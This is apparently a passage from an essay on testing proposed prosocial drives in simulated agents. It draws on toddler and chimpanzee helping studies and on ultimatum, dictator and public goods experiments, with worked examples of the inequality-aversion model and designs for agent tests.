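These studies are good evidence that upbringing and helping are correlated, but not that one causes the other, since mothers may insist more with children who are likely to comply. Urban Ugandan infants also helped no more than British infants, although the Ugandan mothers were more insistent. The urban Ugandan infants were the only group that Vreden's team tested in a school instead of at home, which may have affected how much they helped.

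None of this rules out an innate drive, since Byrnes expects people to learn how and when to help. The nativists and their critics disagree about what children find rewarding at first. Vaish and Chai (2026) still argue in *Beyond the Selfish Child* that morality doesn't come entirely from teaching and discipline. Dahl and Paulus think infants are interested in people first and become concerned for their welfare later, though they don't say that infants are selfish. If Dahl and Paulus are right, a designer needs a drive that rewards joint activity, and the simulated agent might learn concern for others.

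### Chimpanzees and food

Chimpanzees often look less kind when food is involved. In 2005, Joan Silk and colleagues gave chimpanzees two options that fed them equally, one of which also fed a neighbour. The chimpanzees did not choose the generous option more often when a neighbour was present. Keith Jensen and colleagues also found no concern for the neighbour in 2006. In 2011, however, Victoria Horner and colleagues had chimpanzees exchange coloured tokens for food, and most favoured the colour that fed both animals.

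The type of test clearly affects how kindly subjects behave. According to *The perception of prosocial agents by chimpanzees and humans*, tests in which someone needs assistance generally produce kinder behaviour than choices between payoffs. Warneken and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees in the food tasks were busy getting their own food, and that the neighbour did nothing to signal a need. A clear request seems to make helping more likely. Yamamoto, Humle and Tanaka (2009), in *Chimpanzees Help Each Other upon Request*, gave each of two chimpanzees the tool the other needed. *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species* reports that the chimpanzees passed tools more often when the partner begged.

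Claudio Tennie, Keith Jensen and Josep Call raised a more basic doubt in 2016. They gave chimpanzees a device they could release. In one group, releasing it let a neighbour get food, and in the other it stopped the neighbour from getting food. The chimpanzees released it regardless of its effect, so some apparent helping may come from an interest in the apparatus. This could also explain why chimpanzees in the 2007 door experiment released the chain more often when the other chimpanzee approached the door. They may have seen that it needed help, or its activity may have drawn their attention to the chain.

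Human toddlers are not consistent across these tasks either. *Prosocial behavior in toddlerhood and early childhood* found no association at 18 months between spontaneously returning a pen and spontaneously sharing a snack. Some infants are very generous with food, though. In *Altruistic food sharing behavior by human infants after a hunger manipulation*, 10 of the 23 infants who gave fruit to a begging adult did so on every trial. A designer should treat object-return and food-sharing data as separate targets rather than average them into one "helpfulness" score.

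### What the species comparison can show

If toddlers and chimpanzees help for the same reason, the simplest explanation is that their common ancestor had the same motive. That would support an innate drive, particularly because chimpanzees grow up without human lessons about kindness. However, similar behaviour does not establish a shared motive. One species could return a stick out of concern and the other out of interest in the stick. Many of the chimpanzees tested had also dealt with humans for years and may have learned that handing things over gets them rewarded.

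A difference between the species would not show that human helping is learned or that chimpanzees lack the drive. The drive could have evolved in humans after the lineages separated. Chimpanzees might also have it but fail to recognise most kinds of need, or stop treating a neighbour as a friend when there is food to compete for. The ape data are therefore most useful for checking whether a specification that works for toddlers still produces sensible behaviour when goal recognition is poorer and competition over food is stronger. They are too inconsistent to use for setting the strength of a drive.

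### A helping test for agents

To turn the out-of-reach task into a test for an agent, the designer needs a partner the agent has never met and an object only the agent can fetch, and must vary how much the agent gives up to help. The partner either drops the object and reaches for it, or throws it away and ignores it. In both cases the object lands in the same place. The partner never pays or thanks the agent. The two play a short ball game before half of the runs, as in Barragan and Dweck's experiment.

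Suppose each step towards the object subtracts 0.5 from the agent's reward, and the agent fetches the object if the expected total is still positive. The Sympathy Reward agent values the partner's relief at half its size, or 4 for a very upset partner and 2 for a mildly upset one. The Approval Reward agent values a partner's good opinion at 2 and expects to earn it by helping. The goal-contagion agent values the completion of someone else's action at 2. The table shows how many steps each agent would take on the first trial.

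| Situation | Sympathy Reward | Approval Reward | Goal contagion | Null agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner reaches, very upset, sees the helper | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Partner reaches, mildly upset, sees the helper | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Partner reaches, very upset, never learns who helped | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| As in the row above, but the object will injure the partner | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Partner threw the object away | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

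If the object is always one step away, all three motivated agents behave the same way in the first two rows, so the effort of helping has to vary. Varying the level of distress then distinguishes the agent driven by sympathy from the other two, and hiding the helper distinguishes the one driven by approval. The harmful object distinguishes the agent driven by goal contagion, provided that the agents can foresee the injury. The 2006 human experiments correspond only to the second and last rows. Hepach (2017), in *Prosocial Arousal in Children*, notes that children don't express a specific emotion such as sympathy when they remove an obstacle for someone. A designer who wants to compare responses to strong distress therefore also needs data from comforting tasks.

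Two additions deal with the other disputes. To test whether the agent is drawn to joint activity, the designer can put a second object next to the first that the partner doesn't need but would happily play with. An agent that likes joint activity might bring either object, while an agent with Sympathy Reward should bring the one the partner needs. The designer can also let a third agent return the object first and record the watching agent's reward. Sympathy Reward and goal contagion both produce a reward at that moment, but Approval Reward does not, because the third agent gets the credit.

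Repeating the trials is also useful because an Approval Reward agent should help less as it learns that this partner never shows appreciation, unless imagined approval is enough to keep it helping. In the 2008 study, the children who got no response still helped in 89% of later trials.

Unlike most toddlers, the null agent in the table has never learned that handing things over brings rewards. A fairer comparison is a null agent raised by simulated caregivers who reward it for handing them things. It will probably help strangers at first and stop when no reward comes. In the first experiment of 2007, helping did not decline significantly over ten trials, but this is only modest evidence against such an agent, because one that learns slowly would also keep helping that long. If the agent has learned to value handing over an object at 1, and the effort of fetching it subtracts 0.2, it stops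 after five unrewarded acts with a learning rate of 0.3 and after 32 with a learning rate of 0.05.

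## Ultimatum and dictator games

A toddler who returns a crayon gives up a few seconds of play, which is weak evidence of how much the child would sacrifice for someone else. Economic games measure generosity by how much money a person gives up. In both the ultimatum and dictator games, one player proposes how to divide a sum with another, who can refuse the division only in the ultimatum game. Thousands of adults have played both games, mostly in industrial societies, and people in small-scale societies sometimes play very differently. The main findings replicate well, but a simulated agent can reproduce some of them without any concern for fairness.

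### Offers and refusals

Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first ultimatum experiment in 1982, with sums of 4 to 10 German marks. Proposers offered 36.7% of the sum on average, and one responder rejected 1.20 marks out of 4. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers. The average offer was 40.4%, and responders rejected 16.2% of offers.

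The average refusal rate is hard to interpret because it depends on which offers proposers happen to make. Even responders who are quick to refuse unfair offers would refuse nothing if every proposer offered half. A *rejection curve* avoids this problem by showing the proportion of responders who refuse each possible offer. According to *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026), about half of responders refuse offers below 20%. Very few refuse an equal split.

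Some experimenters collect the whole curve with the *strategy method*, asking responders in advance for the lowest offer they would accept. Oosterbeek and colleagues found refusal rates about 13 percentage points higher with this method than when responders reacted to an actual offer. A simulated responder should therefore face the same procedure as the people it is compared with.

The size of the pie had a fairly small effect on offers and refusals. Between the smallest and largest pies in the 75 results, the share offered fell by less than 6 percentage points. Responders refused less often when more money was at stake, but their share mattered much more. Raising the pie by 48% reduced refusals about as much as raising the offer by one percentage point. With a 40% offer from a $37 pie, roughly the average size, the larger pie gives the responder about $7 more, while the larger share gives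 37 cents more.

Economics teachers have since run the game thousands of times on an online teaching platform, mostly without paying the students. The larger sample reveals details that small experiments miss. Proposers favour multiples of 10%, especially 50%. In games that students play only once, the acceptance rate rises with the offer, then jumps by about 16 percentage points at exactly half. Responders take 7.1 seconds on average to answer an equal offer and 10.7 seconds to answer an offer of 49%.

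### Giving when nobody can refuse

In the ultimatum game, a proposer may offer 40% out of fairness or out of fear that the responder will reject a lower offer. The dictator game removes that fear because the recipient cannot refuse. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) combined more than a hundred experiments from 25 years. Dictators gave away 28% on average, but about 36% gave nothing, 17% split the money equally and 5% gave everything. A simulated agent that always gives 28% would match the average but behave like very few of the actual dictators.

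Bilén, Dreber and Johannesson (2020), in *Are Women More Generous Than Men?*, collected raw data from 15,016 dictator decisions. Women gave 4 percentage points more than men, a Cohen's d of 0.16. These figures imply a standard deviation of about 25 points, so the variation among individuals is far larger than the average difference between the sexes.

### The inequality-aversion model

Economists often explain these results with a model from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, in which some people dislike unequal outcomes. For two players, the value of an outcome is

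U = own − a × max(other − own, 0) − b × max(own − other, 0)

where *own* and *other* are the two players' earnings, a is the dislike of being behind, and b is the dislike of being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so a is at least as large as b. They also keep b below 1, because anyone with a higher b would burn money just to reduce their lead.

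To find the lowest offer that a responder accepts, suppose that the pie is 1 and the offer is s, which is less than half. The proposer keeps 1 − s, so the responder ends up behind by 1 − 2s. Accepting is worth

s − a(1 − 2s) = s(1 + 2a) − a

Refusing leaves both players with nothing and is worth 0. The responder therefore accepts if

s ≥ a / (1 + 2a)

If a is 0.5, the lowest acceptable share is 0.5/2, or 25%. If a is 1, it is 1/3, or about 33%. This threshold stays below one half however large a becomes, so no responder in this model refuses an equal split.

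Fehr and Schmidt illustrated the model with four types of people, in proportions chosen to fit ultimatum experiments. Each type rejects offers below a different threshold, so together the four types produce a rejection curve.

| Dislike of being behind (a) | Proportion of people | Lowest acceptable offer | Responders who refuse an offer just below this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | Anything | – |
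| 0.5 | 30% | 25% | 70% |
| 1 | 30% | 33% | 40% |
| 4 | 10% | 44% | 10% |

A proposer who cares only about money and knows this curve should offer a third of the pie. Nine in ten responders accept that offer, so the proposer expects to keep 0.9 × 2/3, or 60% of the pie. Offering a quarter yields 0.6 × 3/4, or 45%, and offering 44% yields 56%. Fear of refusal alone could therefore explain most of the 40% that real proposers offer.

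In the dictator game, only b matters. A dictator who gives away g, up to half the pie, gets

(1 − g) − b(1 − 2g) = 1 − b + (2b − 1)g

If b is below 0.5, every unit given makes the dictator worse off, so the dictator does best by giving nothing. If b is above 0.5, giving half is best. In Fehr and Schmidt's illustration, 40% of people have a b of 0.6 and everyone else has 0.25 or less, so 40% of dictators should split equally and 60% should give nothing.

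The average gift would then be 20%, which is close to the usual result in standard experiments according to *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007), though lower than Engel's 28%. But the distribution does not match Engel's data, in which only 17% of dictators split equally and about four in ten gave some amount other than nothing, half or everything. Fehr and Schmidt recognised that gifts between nothing and half require a version of the model in which the dislike of being ahead grows faster as the lead widens.

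A dictator who gives nothing may still care about the other player. If b is 0.3, giving away $1 narrows the gap by $2, which is worth only $0.60 to the dictator, less than the $1 it costs. If the experimenter triples every gift, giving away $1 narrows the gap by $4, which is worth $1.20, so the dictator gives. This helps reconcile the many dictators who give nothing with the conclusion in *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2025) that a large majority of people have some kind of social preference.

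*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combined 289 estimates of the two weights from 40 articles. The mean was 0.467 for a (95% interval 0.302 to 0.642) and 0.331 for b. A responder with the mean a would refuse any offer below 24% of the total, and this threshold would be 19% or 28% at the ends of the interval. A dictator with the mean b would give nothing, so if a designer gives every agent the average weights, no dictator will give anything.

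### Why the weights do not identify a drive

A programmer could use the formula as a drive specification, but a and b summarize choices, and quite different motives can produce the same choices.

Anger is one of them. In Byrnes's account, an insulting offer might make the responder see the proposer as an enemy and take pleasure in the proposer's loss. Suppose each unit the proposer earns is worth −k to such a responder. Accepting is then worth s − k(1 − s), and the lowest acceptable offer is k/(1 + k). This is 25% when k is 1/3 and 33% when k is 1/2, the same thresholds as when a is 0.5 and 1. In general, setting k to a/(1 + a) gives the same threshold, so we cannot use the rejection curve to distinguish dislike of inequality from hostility.

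Changing who makes the offer can separate a dislike of unequal outcomes from hostility toward people who treat the responder badly. An agent that dislikes unequal outcomes should refuse a low offer just as often when a computer or a disinterested third party makes it, because the money is the same. An agent that is hostile only to people who treat it badly has less reason to refuse, because the other player didn't choose the offer. Human responders refuse these offers less often than low offers the other player chose, which suggests that intentions matter, although a person could have both motives.

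Sympathy Reward alone predicts no refusals, because refusing hurts both players. An engineer who fixes Byrnes's friend-or-enemy setting at "friend" should therefore expect the agent to accept every offer, unless something else gives it a reason to refuse.

The sharp jump at 50% is another problem for the formula. A responder who refuses an offer of 49% must have an a of at least 24.5, about fifty times the average estimate. It seems more likely that many people treat an equal split as a rule and 49% as breaking it. They could have learned that rule from parents or friends.

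Studies of other animals provide little support for an innate dislike of getting less than others. In *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, Ritov, Völter and colleagues pooled experiments in which animals could accept or refuse what they were offered, and found no sign of it. As with helping, humans could have the drive even if other animals don't.

When the same people play several games, the weights a and b estimated from one game predict the overall results of another fairly well but predict each person's choices poorly. If a and b measured fixed strengths of two drives, they should predict individual choices better.

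### How the setting changes giving

Engel points out that one standard statistical model of dictator games assumes that some dictators would take money if they could. In an earlier experiment by List, each player received $5, and the dictator received another $5 to share. Some dictators could only give, while others could also take from the recipient. In the last version, both players first earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour.

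| What the dictator could do | Dictators | Gave something | Average transfer to the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| The same, with earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

The inequality-aversion model does not predict the fall in giving. A dictator whose b is above 0.5 gives $2.50 in the first version, which leaves both players with $7.50, and should give the same amount when taking becomes possible. Only dictators who were giving nothing should respond to the new option. A null agent also fails to match the data, because it takes as much as it can in every version, whereas two-thirds of List's dictators who had earned their money neither gave nor took.

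Bardsley (2008), in *Dictator game giving*, also found that letting people take money could reverse their generosity, and suggested that dictator giving may be an artefact of the experiment. Cappelen and colleagues (2013) saw the proportion of givers fall from 74% to 34% when taking was allowed. Engel found no significant effect of taking options, but Zhang and Ortmann (2014), in *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments*, repeated the analysis and found a substantial one.

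Abraham and Krčál (2026), in *Dictator Giving When Recipients Can Opt Out*, tested 144 dictators and got a smaller drop, from 64% to 42%. They thought giving might be steadier if the game resembled a request for help, so in two other versions recipients chose whether to enter. In those versions, the proportion fell from 50% to 43%. But chance could easily have produced the difference between the two drops, so the experiment is weak evidence that letting recipients choose made giving steadier.

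Abraham and Krčál also asked dictators to guess what recipients expected. When dictators could only give, they guessed that recipients expected to gain about 25 units on average. When dictators could take and recipients had no choice about entering, they guessed that recipients expected to lose about 17 units. This fits Approval Reward, since a dictator who believes that others expect less can win their approval while keeping more money. Sympathy Reward might also contribute, if dictators think that a recipient who expected to lose money will be content to keep it.

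The description of the game matters even when the possible outcomes don't change. *Taking games* (Flage, 2025) pooled 7,262 offers from 39 experiments and found that dictators leave recipients more when the task is to take money from them than when it is to give them money. This is consistent with List's result. Adding an option to take makes keeping everything look less selfish, while describing the whole choice as taking may make keeping everything look more selfish. *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, a meta-analysis of 33 studies, reports that dictators also leave recipients more when the two are dividing a loss.

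Anonymity is the most direct test of Approval Reward. In the 1990s, Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues ran dictator games in which even the experimenter could not tell who had given what, and giving fell by about half. Sympathy Reward alone should produce no change, because a gift is worth the same to the recipient either way. The remaining gifts could come from sympathy, imagined approval, or doubt that the choices were really anonymous.

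A 2007 experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang gave some dictators an excuse to be selfish by letting them avoid learning how their choice affected the recipient. In the first version, dictators chose between $6 for themselves with $1 for the recipient, and $5 for each. About three-quarters chose $5 each. In the second version, dictators saw only their own payoffs, $6 or $5. The $6 option was equally likely to leave the recipient with $1 or $5, and dictators could click a button to find out which for free. Of these dictators, 44% did not click. When the hidden payoffs were the same as in the first version, only 38% chose $5 each.

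The groups were small (19 dictators in the first version and 32 in the second), but later experiments support the result. Linh Vu and colleagues pooled those experiments in 2023 and found that about 40% of people chose not to know, and that having this option made generous choices about 16 percentage points less common.

An agent whose Sympathy Reward depends on the recipient's actual payoff should learn to click, because the information is free and helps it choose well. If the reward depends only on what the agent knows, the agent may do better by staying ignorant and taking the $6, which is the kind of looking away that Byrnes expects. Approval Reward also gives the agent a reason not to click, since not knowing is a better excuse for a selfish choice than not caring.

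Some people will even pay to avoid the decision. In a 2006 experiment, Dana and colleagues let dictators leave a $10 game with $9, and the recipient then got nothing and never heard about the game. About a third left. An agent that cared only about the two payoffs would not leave, because it could stay, keep all $10 and give nothing. Almost nobody left when the recipient would not hear about the game either way. The dictators were apparently paying to avoid the recipient's disappointment or disapproval.

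These results are a serious objection to treating a gift in one dictator game as a measure of how much someone cares about strangers. They also weaken any claim that giving in the laboratory predicts conduct elsewhere. But people respond to the setting in a regular way. In the experiments by List, Cappelen, and Abraham and Krčál, the option to take lowered the proportion of givers by 36, 40 and 22 percentage points. A designer can try to match such a shift in a simulated agent. The shift is harder to match by accident than an average gift, because adjusting a single weight will not usually produce it. The agent must also have learned what others expect in each setting.

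### Fair offers without a fairness drive

Zheng and colleagues review work in which two simulated players use *Q-learning*, a method that keeps a running estimate of the long-term reward from each action. Each player's only reward is the share it receives. The players take turns as proposer and responder. The proposer makes a low, equal or high offer, and the responder sets a low, equal or high minimum to accept. Each player remembers what both did in the previous round. If the players change their estimates slowly and give enough weight to future rewards, they often settle on equal splits. As with people, higher offers succeed more often.

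The players first abandon combinations that lead to failed deals, then drift either to low offers that the responder accepts or to equal splits. A responder who refuses a low offer loses that amount immediately, but can gain more later if the refusal teaches the proposer to offer more.

A simplified example shows why patience matters. A responder who refuses 20% of the pie loses 0.2. If the proposer then offers half every time, the responder gains an extra 0.3 in each later turn as responder. The players swap roles each round, so the first gain arrives two rounds later. With a discount factor γ, refusing pays if

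0.3 × γ² / (1 − γ²) > 0.2

which requires γ to be above about 0.63. A less patient learner does better by accepting the low offer.

These results don't establish that people learn fairness in the same way. The simulated players meet the same partner repeatedly, while most human players in the laboratory face a stranger once. The simulated players also have only one option between low and high, which is exactly half. Zheng and colleagues add that other models of learning might produce similar behaviour, and that the principles behind these models have not yet been tested directly with people.

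The simulations nevertheless show that a designer needs a null agent with no fairness drive but with experience of bargaining. It should first bargain repeatedly with familiar partners, as people do all their lives, and then play one-off games with strangers. If it still makes fair offers and refuses unfair ones, a match with human bargainers is not evidence for a fairness drive. People may bring habits from repeated bargaining into the laboratory. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that proposers offer slightly more in their first game than after practice. The proposers may be gradually unlearning a habit, but they may also be learning how little they need to offer.

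Other games make better tests of whether a fairness drive has any effect. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) included the two inequality terms in the reward in several games. In one, Clean Up, apples keep growing only if some agents spend time cleaning a river, which earns them nothing directly. Agents that learn from their own rewards alone fail to cooperate. With the inequality terms, the dislike of being ahead gives agents a reason to share the cleaning, and in games that allow punishment, the dislike of being behind gives them a reason to punish those who take more.

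To apply the formula over time, the designer also has to decide which earnings the agent compares. Mohamed and colleagues use a running total in which older rewards count for less. An agent using this total might accept a low offer after a run of good luck, while one that compares only the current round would refuse it. The laboratory data don't show which comparison is right, because most experiments pair strangers for a single round.

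### Which results to match

Average offers are the least useful target. The observed average is 40% of the stake, which lies between the third that a purely selfish but well-informed proposer would offer and the half that a very fair one would. A designer can match this average by adjusting fairness, fear of refusal or randomness, so it mainly helps catch agents that are badly wrong.

Rejection curves are better because they show how responders react to each offer and don't depend on what proposers think. A designer should match the curves for offers from people and from computers together, using the same method of asking in the human and simulated experiments. The agent should also match these curves more closely than a null agent trained in repeated bargaining does.

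The two drives that Byrnes proposes, Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, are best tested on how behavior changes across conditions. A designer could set the strength of each drive using the full distribution of gifts in the ordinary dictator game, including the 36% of players who give nothing. The designer could then keep those strengths fixed, change only the setting, and test the simulation against the taking and anonymity experiments. Inequality aversion fits ultimatum offers well but fails both tests.

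## Public goods experiments and the mix of cooperator types

In a public goods game, people can base their contributions on what the rest of the group gives. Many give more when others give more, some never give anything, and a few follow other patterns. A simulated population should reproduce this mix, because two populations with the same average behaviour can have very different outcomes.

### Contribution schedules

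A player who contributes little may be selfish, or may expect everyone else to contribute little. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, separated these possibilities with a version of the strategy method. They had 44 students in Zurich play once in groups of four, with 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4 tokens to every player for each token contributed. Each student chose an ordinary contribution, then filled in a table stating how much they would give for each average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20 tokens. A player who understands the game and wants only money would enter 0 in every row. In each group, three students made their ordinary contributions, and the fourth, chosen at random, contributed the amount their table listed for the average of those three.

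Thirteen students did so, which makes them *free riders*. Another 22 were *conditional cooperators*, who give more the more others give. Only four of these matched the others exactly, and most of the rest gave somewhat less. Six students roughly matched the others up to 10 tokens, then gave less and less as the others gave more. One always gave a single token, and two followed no clear pattern.

In *Conditional Cooperation*, Thöni and Volk (2018) collected 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations. Researchers had not always sorted people by the same criteria, so Thöni and Volk redefined the types using the correlation between a person's contributions and those of the others. The types are free riders, conditional cooperators, unconditional cooperators (who give the same amount whatever the others do), "triangle" cooperators (whose giving rises and then falls) and everyone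 else. Conditional cooperation was still the most common pattern and free riding was frequent, but unconditional cooperation was very rare. Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin (2022) give the average share of conditional cooperators as 62% in *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*.

The shares of cooperator types vary between samples. In *Conditional cooperation*, Eichenseer and Moser (2019) tested 232 Americans online and classified 79% as conditional cooperators and 14% as free riders. FORRT's entry on the 2001 study lists a Russian replication in which the share of conditional cooperators was similar to that in the Swiss sample, but the mix of other types was different. A designer should therefore choose one human sample and sort the agents by the rules used for that sample.

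Eichenseer and Moser also checked whether people keep their type in another game. In a sequential prisoner's dilemma, one player chooses whether to send or keep some points, and then the other player chooses. Of the 134 people who would send only if the first player had sent, 93% were also conditional cooperators in the public goods game. But of the 78 who would always keep their points, only 27 were free riders in the public goods game, and 44 were conditional cooperators. The second game is a good held-out test because a designer can fit agents to the contribution tables, then check whether the agents that always keep their points in the second game show a similar mix of public goods types.

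### Decline over repeated rounds

When the same group plays many rounds, contributions usually fall. *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* (Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher, 2023) found a drop of about 0.35 tokens per round, or roughly 3 tokens in total, in a ten-round experiment with groups of three.

Fischbacher and colleagues suggest that the contribution tables can explain this decline. Free riders pull the average down, and conditional cooperators respond by giving less. Since most conditional cooperators give a little less than the others do, contributions would drift downwards even without free riders. The speed of the decline depends on the mix of types in the group.

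### One average, two populations

Suppose that everyone in one population gives half of what the others give on average, while a second population is split evenly between people who match the others' average and people who give nothing. If the other three players average 12 tokens, everyone in the first population gives 6, while people in the second give 12 or 0, which also averages 6. The two populations have the same average contribution in every row of the table, and the same average earnings. When the others average 12, a half-matcher earns 20 − 6 + 0.4 × 42 = 30.8 tokens, a full matcher earns 27.2 and a free rider earns 34.4, and the average of the last two is also 30.8.

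The difference shows up when people play repeatedly. Suppose everyone gives 10 tokens in the first round, and matchers then respond to the average of what the other three gave in the previous round. In a group of four half-matchers, contributions halve every round. In a group of two full matchers and two free riders, the matchers give 10 in round 2, but each sees one contribution of 10 and two of zero, so they give 3.3 in round 3. Four full matchers keep giving 10 indefinitely. With random assignment, one group in sixteen would consist entirely of full matchers.

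| Round | Average contribution if everyone matches half | Average contribution if half match fully and half give nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 1.67 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.70 |

The two populations have identical averages for the first three rounds. By round 10, cooperation has collapsed throughout the first population, while a few groups in the second still cooperate as much as they did at the start. A designer who fitted only the average schedule would not have predicted that those groups would keep cooperating.

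The *earth mover's distance* measures how far apart the populations are. We pair each member of one population with a member of the other so that their tables differ as little as possible overall, then average the differences across pairs. A half-matcher's table differs from a full matcher's by 0 tokens in the first row, 0.5 in the second, and so on up to 10 in the last, an average of 5. It differs from a free rider's table by the same amounts. Every possible pair therefore differs by 5 tokens on average, so the distance between the populations is 5 tokens, even though their average schedules are identical.

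By comparison, suppose a simulation produces 60% full matchers and 40% free riders when the human target is 50% of each. We can pair nine-tenths of the agents with people who have identical tables. The remaining tenth are full matchers paired with free riders. The tables in each of these pairs differ by 10 tokens on average, so the distance is 0.1 × 10 = 1 token. This simulation gets the average slightly wrong but is much closer to the target than a population of half-matchers.

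Real populations contain both kinds of matcher. Eichenseer and Moser used a clustering method to group similar tables. They found that 40% of people fell into a group that matched others about one for one, and 39% into a group that gave more when others gave more but matched them only partly. Another 19% gave little or nothing, and 3% gave a lot whatever the others did.

Two samples from the same population will differ by chance, so a distance of zero is too strict a target. A designer can repeatedly split the human sample into random halves and measure the distance between them. This shows roughly how close a good simulation would likely get with samples of that size.

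### What different drives predict

Each contributed token costs the giver 0.6 and brings the other three players 1.2 in total. An agent whose Sympathy Reward gives their combined gain a weight of w should contribute if 1.2w > 0.6, or w > 0.5. This decision doesn't depend on what the others contribute. Agents give everything if w is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below, so varying the strength of sympathy produces free riders and unconditional cooperators, whom Thöni and Volk found to be very rare.

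Researchers specifying the drive must also choose whether the agent cares about the others' total gain or their average gain. Villin and Dimitrakakis apply the weight λ to the average. Each token raises the others' average reward by 0.4, so λ must exceed 1.5 before the agent gives anything. An agent that values the others' average reward as much as its own would therefore be a free rider.

A dislike of being ahead fits the human pattern better. If the other three players give the same amount, a player who gives one token less gains 0.6 tokens and moves one token further ahead of each of them. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, where b measures the dislike of being ahead, a player with b above 0.6 matches the others and a player with a lower b gives nothing. Varying b produces full matchers and free riders, but not the many people who match only partly.

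Byrnes's friend-or-enemy setting could also make sympathy conditional, if low contributors start to register as enemies. Approval Reward could have a similar effect if people disapprove of anyone who gives less than the rest. But the students in Zurich played only once and did not learn whose table had counted, so Approval Reward would have had to act mostly through imagined approval.

### Are conditional cooperators confused?

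This assumes that people who enter rising contributions in the table know that giving costs them money. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, challenged that assumption by having people play with computers, which cannot benefit from a gift. The players divided into the same types as they did with human partners, and those who misunderstood the game tended to cooperate more.

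Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin repeated the comparison with 845 people, each of whom filled in one table for human partners and another for computers that contributed at random. For the computer table, players had to click a button to confirm they understood that their group contained only computers.

| | With people | With computers |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Free riders | 10% | 17% |
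| Other types | 15% | 15% |
| Average contribution in the table | 6.8 tokens | 6.0 tokens |

Someone who cares about fairness and understands the game should cooperate conditionally with people and give computers nothing. Only 7% of participants did this, while 65% cooperated conditionally with both. The numbers already filled in on the table also affected their answers. When every box started at zero, 19 of 64 participants gave the computers nothing, compared with one of 64 when every box started at 20.

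Granulo and colleagues report that explaining the game makes little difference. They told some of their 93 students that contributing nothing would earn them the most, whatever the others did. Of the students told this, 67% were conditional cooperators, compared with 60% of those who got ordinary instructions. Confusion about the best strategy therefore seems unlikely to explain all conditional cooperation. But the explanation did not significantly improve scores on a quiz about the game, so it may not have removed much confusion. The experiment could also reliably detect an effect on ordinary contributions only if it was large, about 3.8 tokens or more.

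In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) required people to answer a quiz correctly before playing. Only 2.5% to 4% then gave the wrong answer when asked how to earn the most. They concluded that social preferences explain most giving to people, and suggested that giving to computers may come from social norms.

Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that 74% of players in one of Wang's studies failed a different question, about whether the most profitable contribution depends on what others give. Some may have thought their contribution could influence the others in the same round. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, add that Wang's team had no comparison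 group with ordinary instructions, and that players still gave substantial amounts to computers. In their reply to Strømland, Wang and colleagues argue that researchers should minimise confusion instead of using it to explain cooperation.

Researchers have a similar dispute about why contributions decline. If people start out confused, they may give less over time because they learn that giving costs them money. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin varied whether players could see their own earnings. Contributions declined most when they could, whether or not they could also see what the others gave. Burton-Chellew and West compared 237 published games in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* and favour the same explanation. Granulo and colleagues, however, found no clear difference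 in the rate of decline between students who knew that giving nothing paid best and students with ordinary instructions.

The results with computer partners are strong evidence that a rising contribution table does not, by itself, measure concern for others. Confusion may not explain the whole pattern, because people may also bring a habit of matching others into a game where it makes no sense. The 0.8-token difference in giving between human and computer partners is the part that most clearly depends on someone else benefiting. The social part of giving could be larger than this if habits carry over to computers, or smaller if filling in both tables suggested to people that they should treat the two kinds of partner differently.

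### A machine-partner control for agents

Tests of agents need the same control. The agent should fill in the table once for partners that earn rewards and once for devices that contribute random amounts and earn nothing, and it must be able to tell the partners from the devices. An agent with Sympathy Reward that understands the game should give the devices nothing. If it gives them almost as much as it gives the other agents, its contributions are poor evidence of sympathy.

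The designer can test an agent's understanding more directly than a quiz can test a person's. Many learning agents estimate how much reward each action brings. The designer can record the game earnings separately from the social reward and train a second estimate on the earnings alone. That estimate should fall by 0.6 for each token contributed. If it doesn't, the agent is confused in much the same sense as Burton-Chellew's players.

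Null agents are also worth testing at several stages of training. An untrained agent that picks a number from 0 to 20 at random contributes 10 tokens on average, and its contributions fall towards zero as it learns. This decline can resemble the one seen in human contributions, even though the agent has no social drive. As with bargaining, other null agents should first practise in groups that stay together, where matching others' contributions might earn them more.

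Most people hardly distinguish between human and computer partners in this task, which is a further problem for a designer who wants to explain human behaviour. An agent that gives nothing to computers shows a clear social motive, and an engineer would probably prefer it, even though it doesn't behave like most of the 845 players.

### Where a mix of types could come from

A simulated population could contain several types because its members have drives of different strengths. Members with the same drive could also become different types if some grew up among generous partners and others among free riders. Or identical agents could discover different strategies by chance early in training and stick to them.

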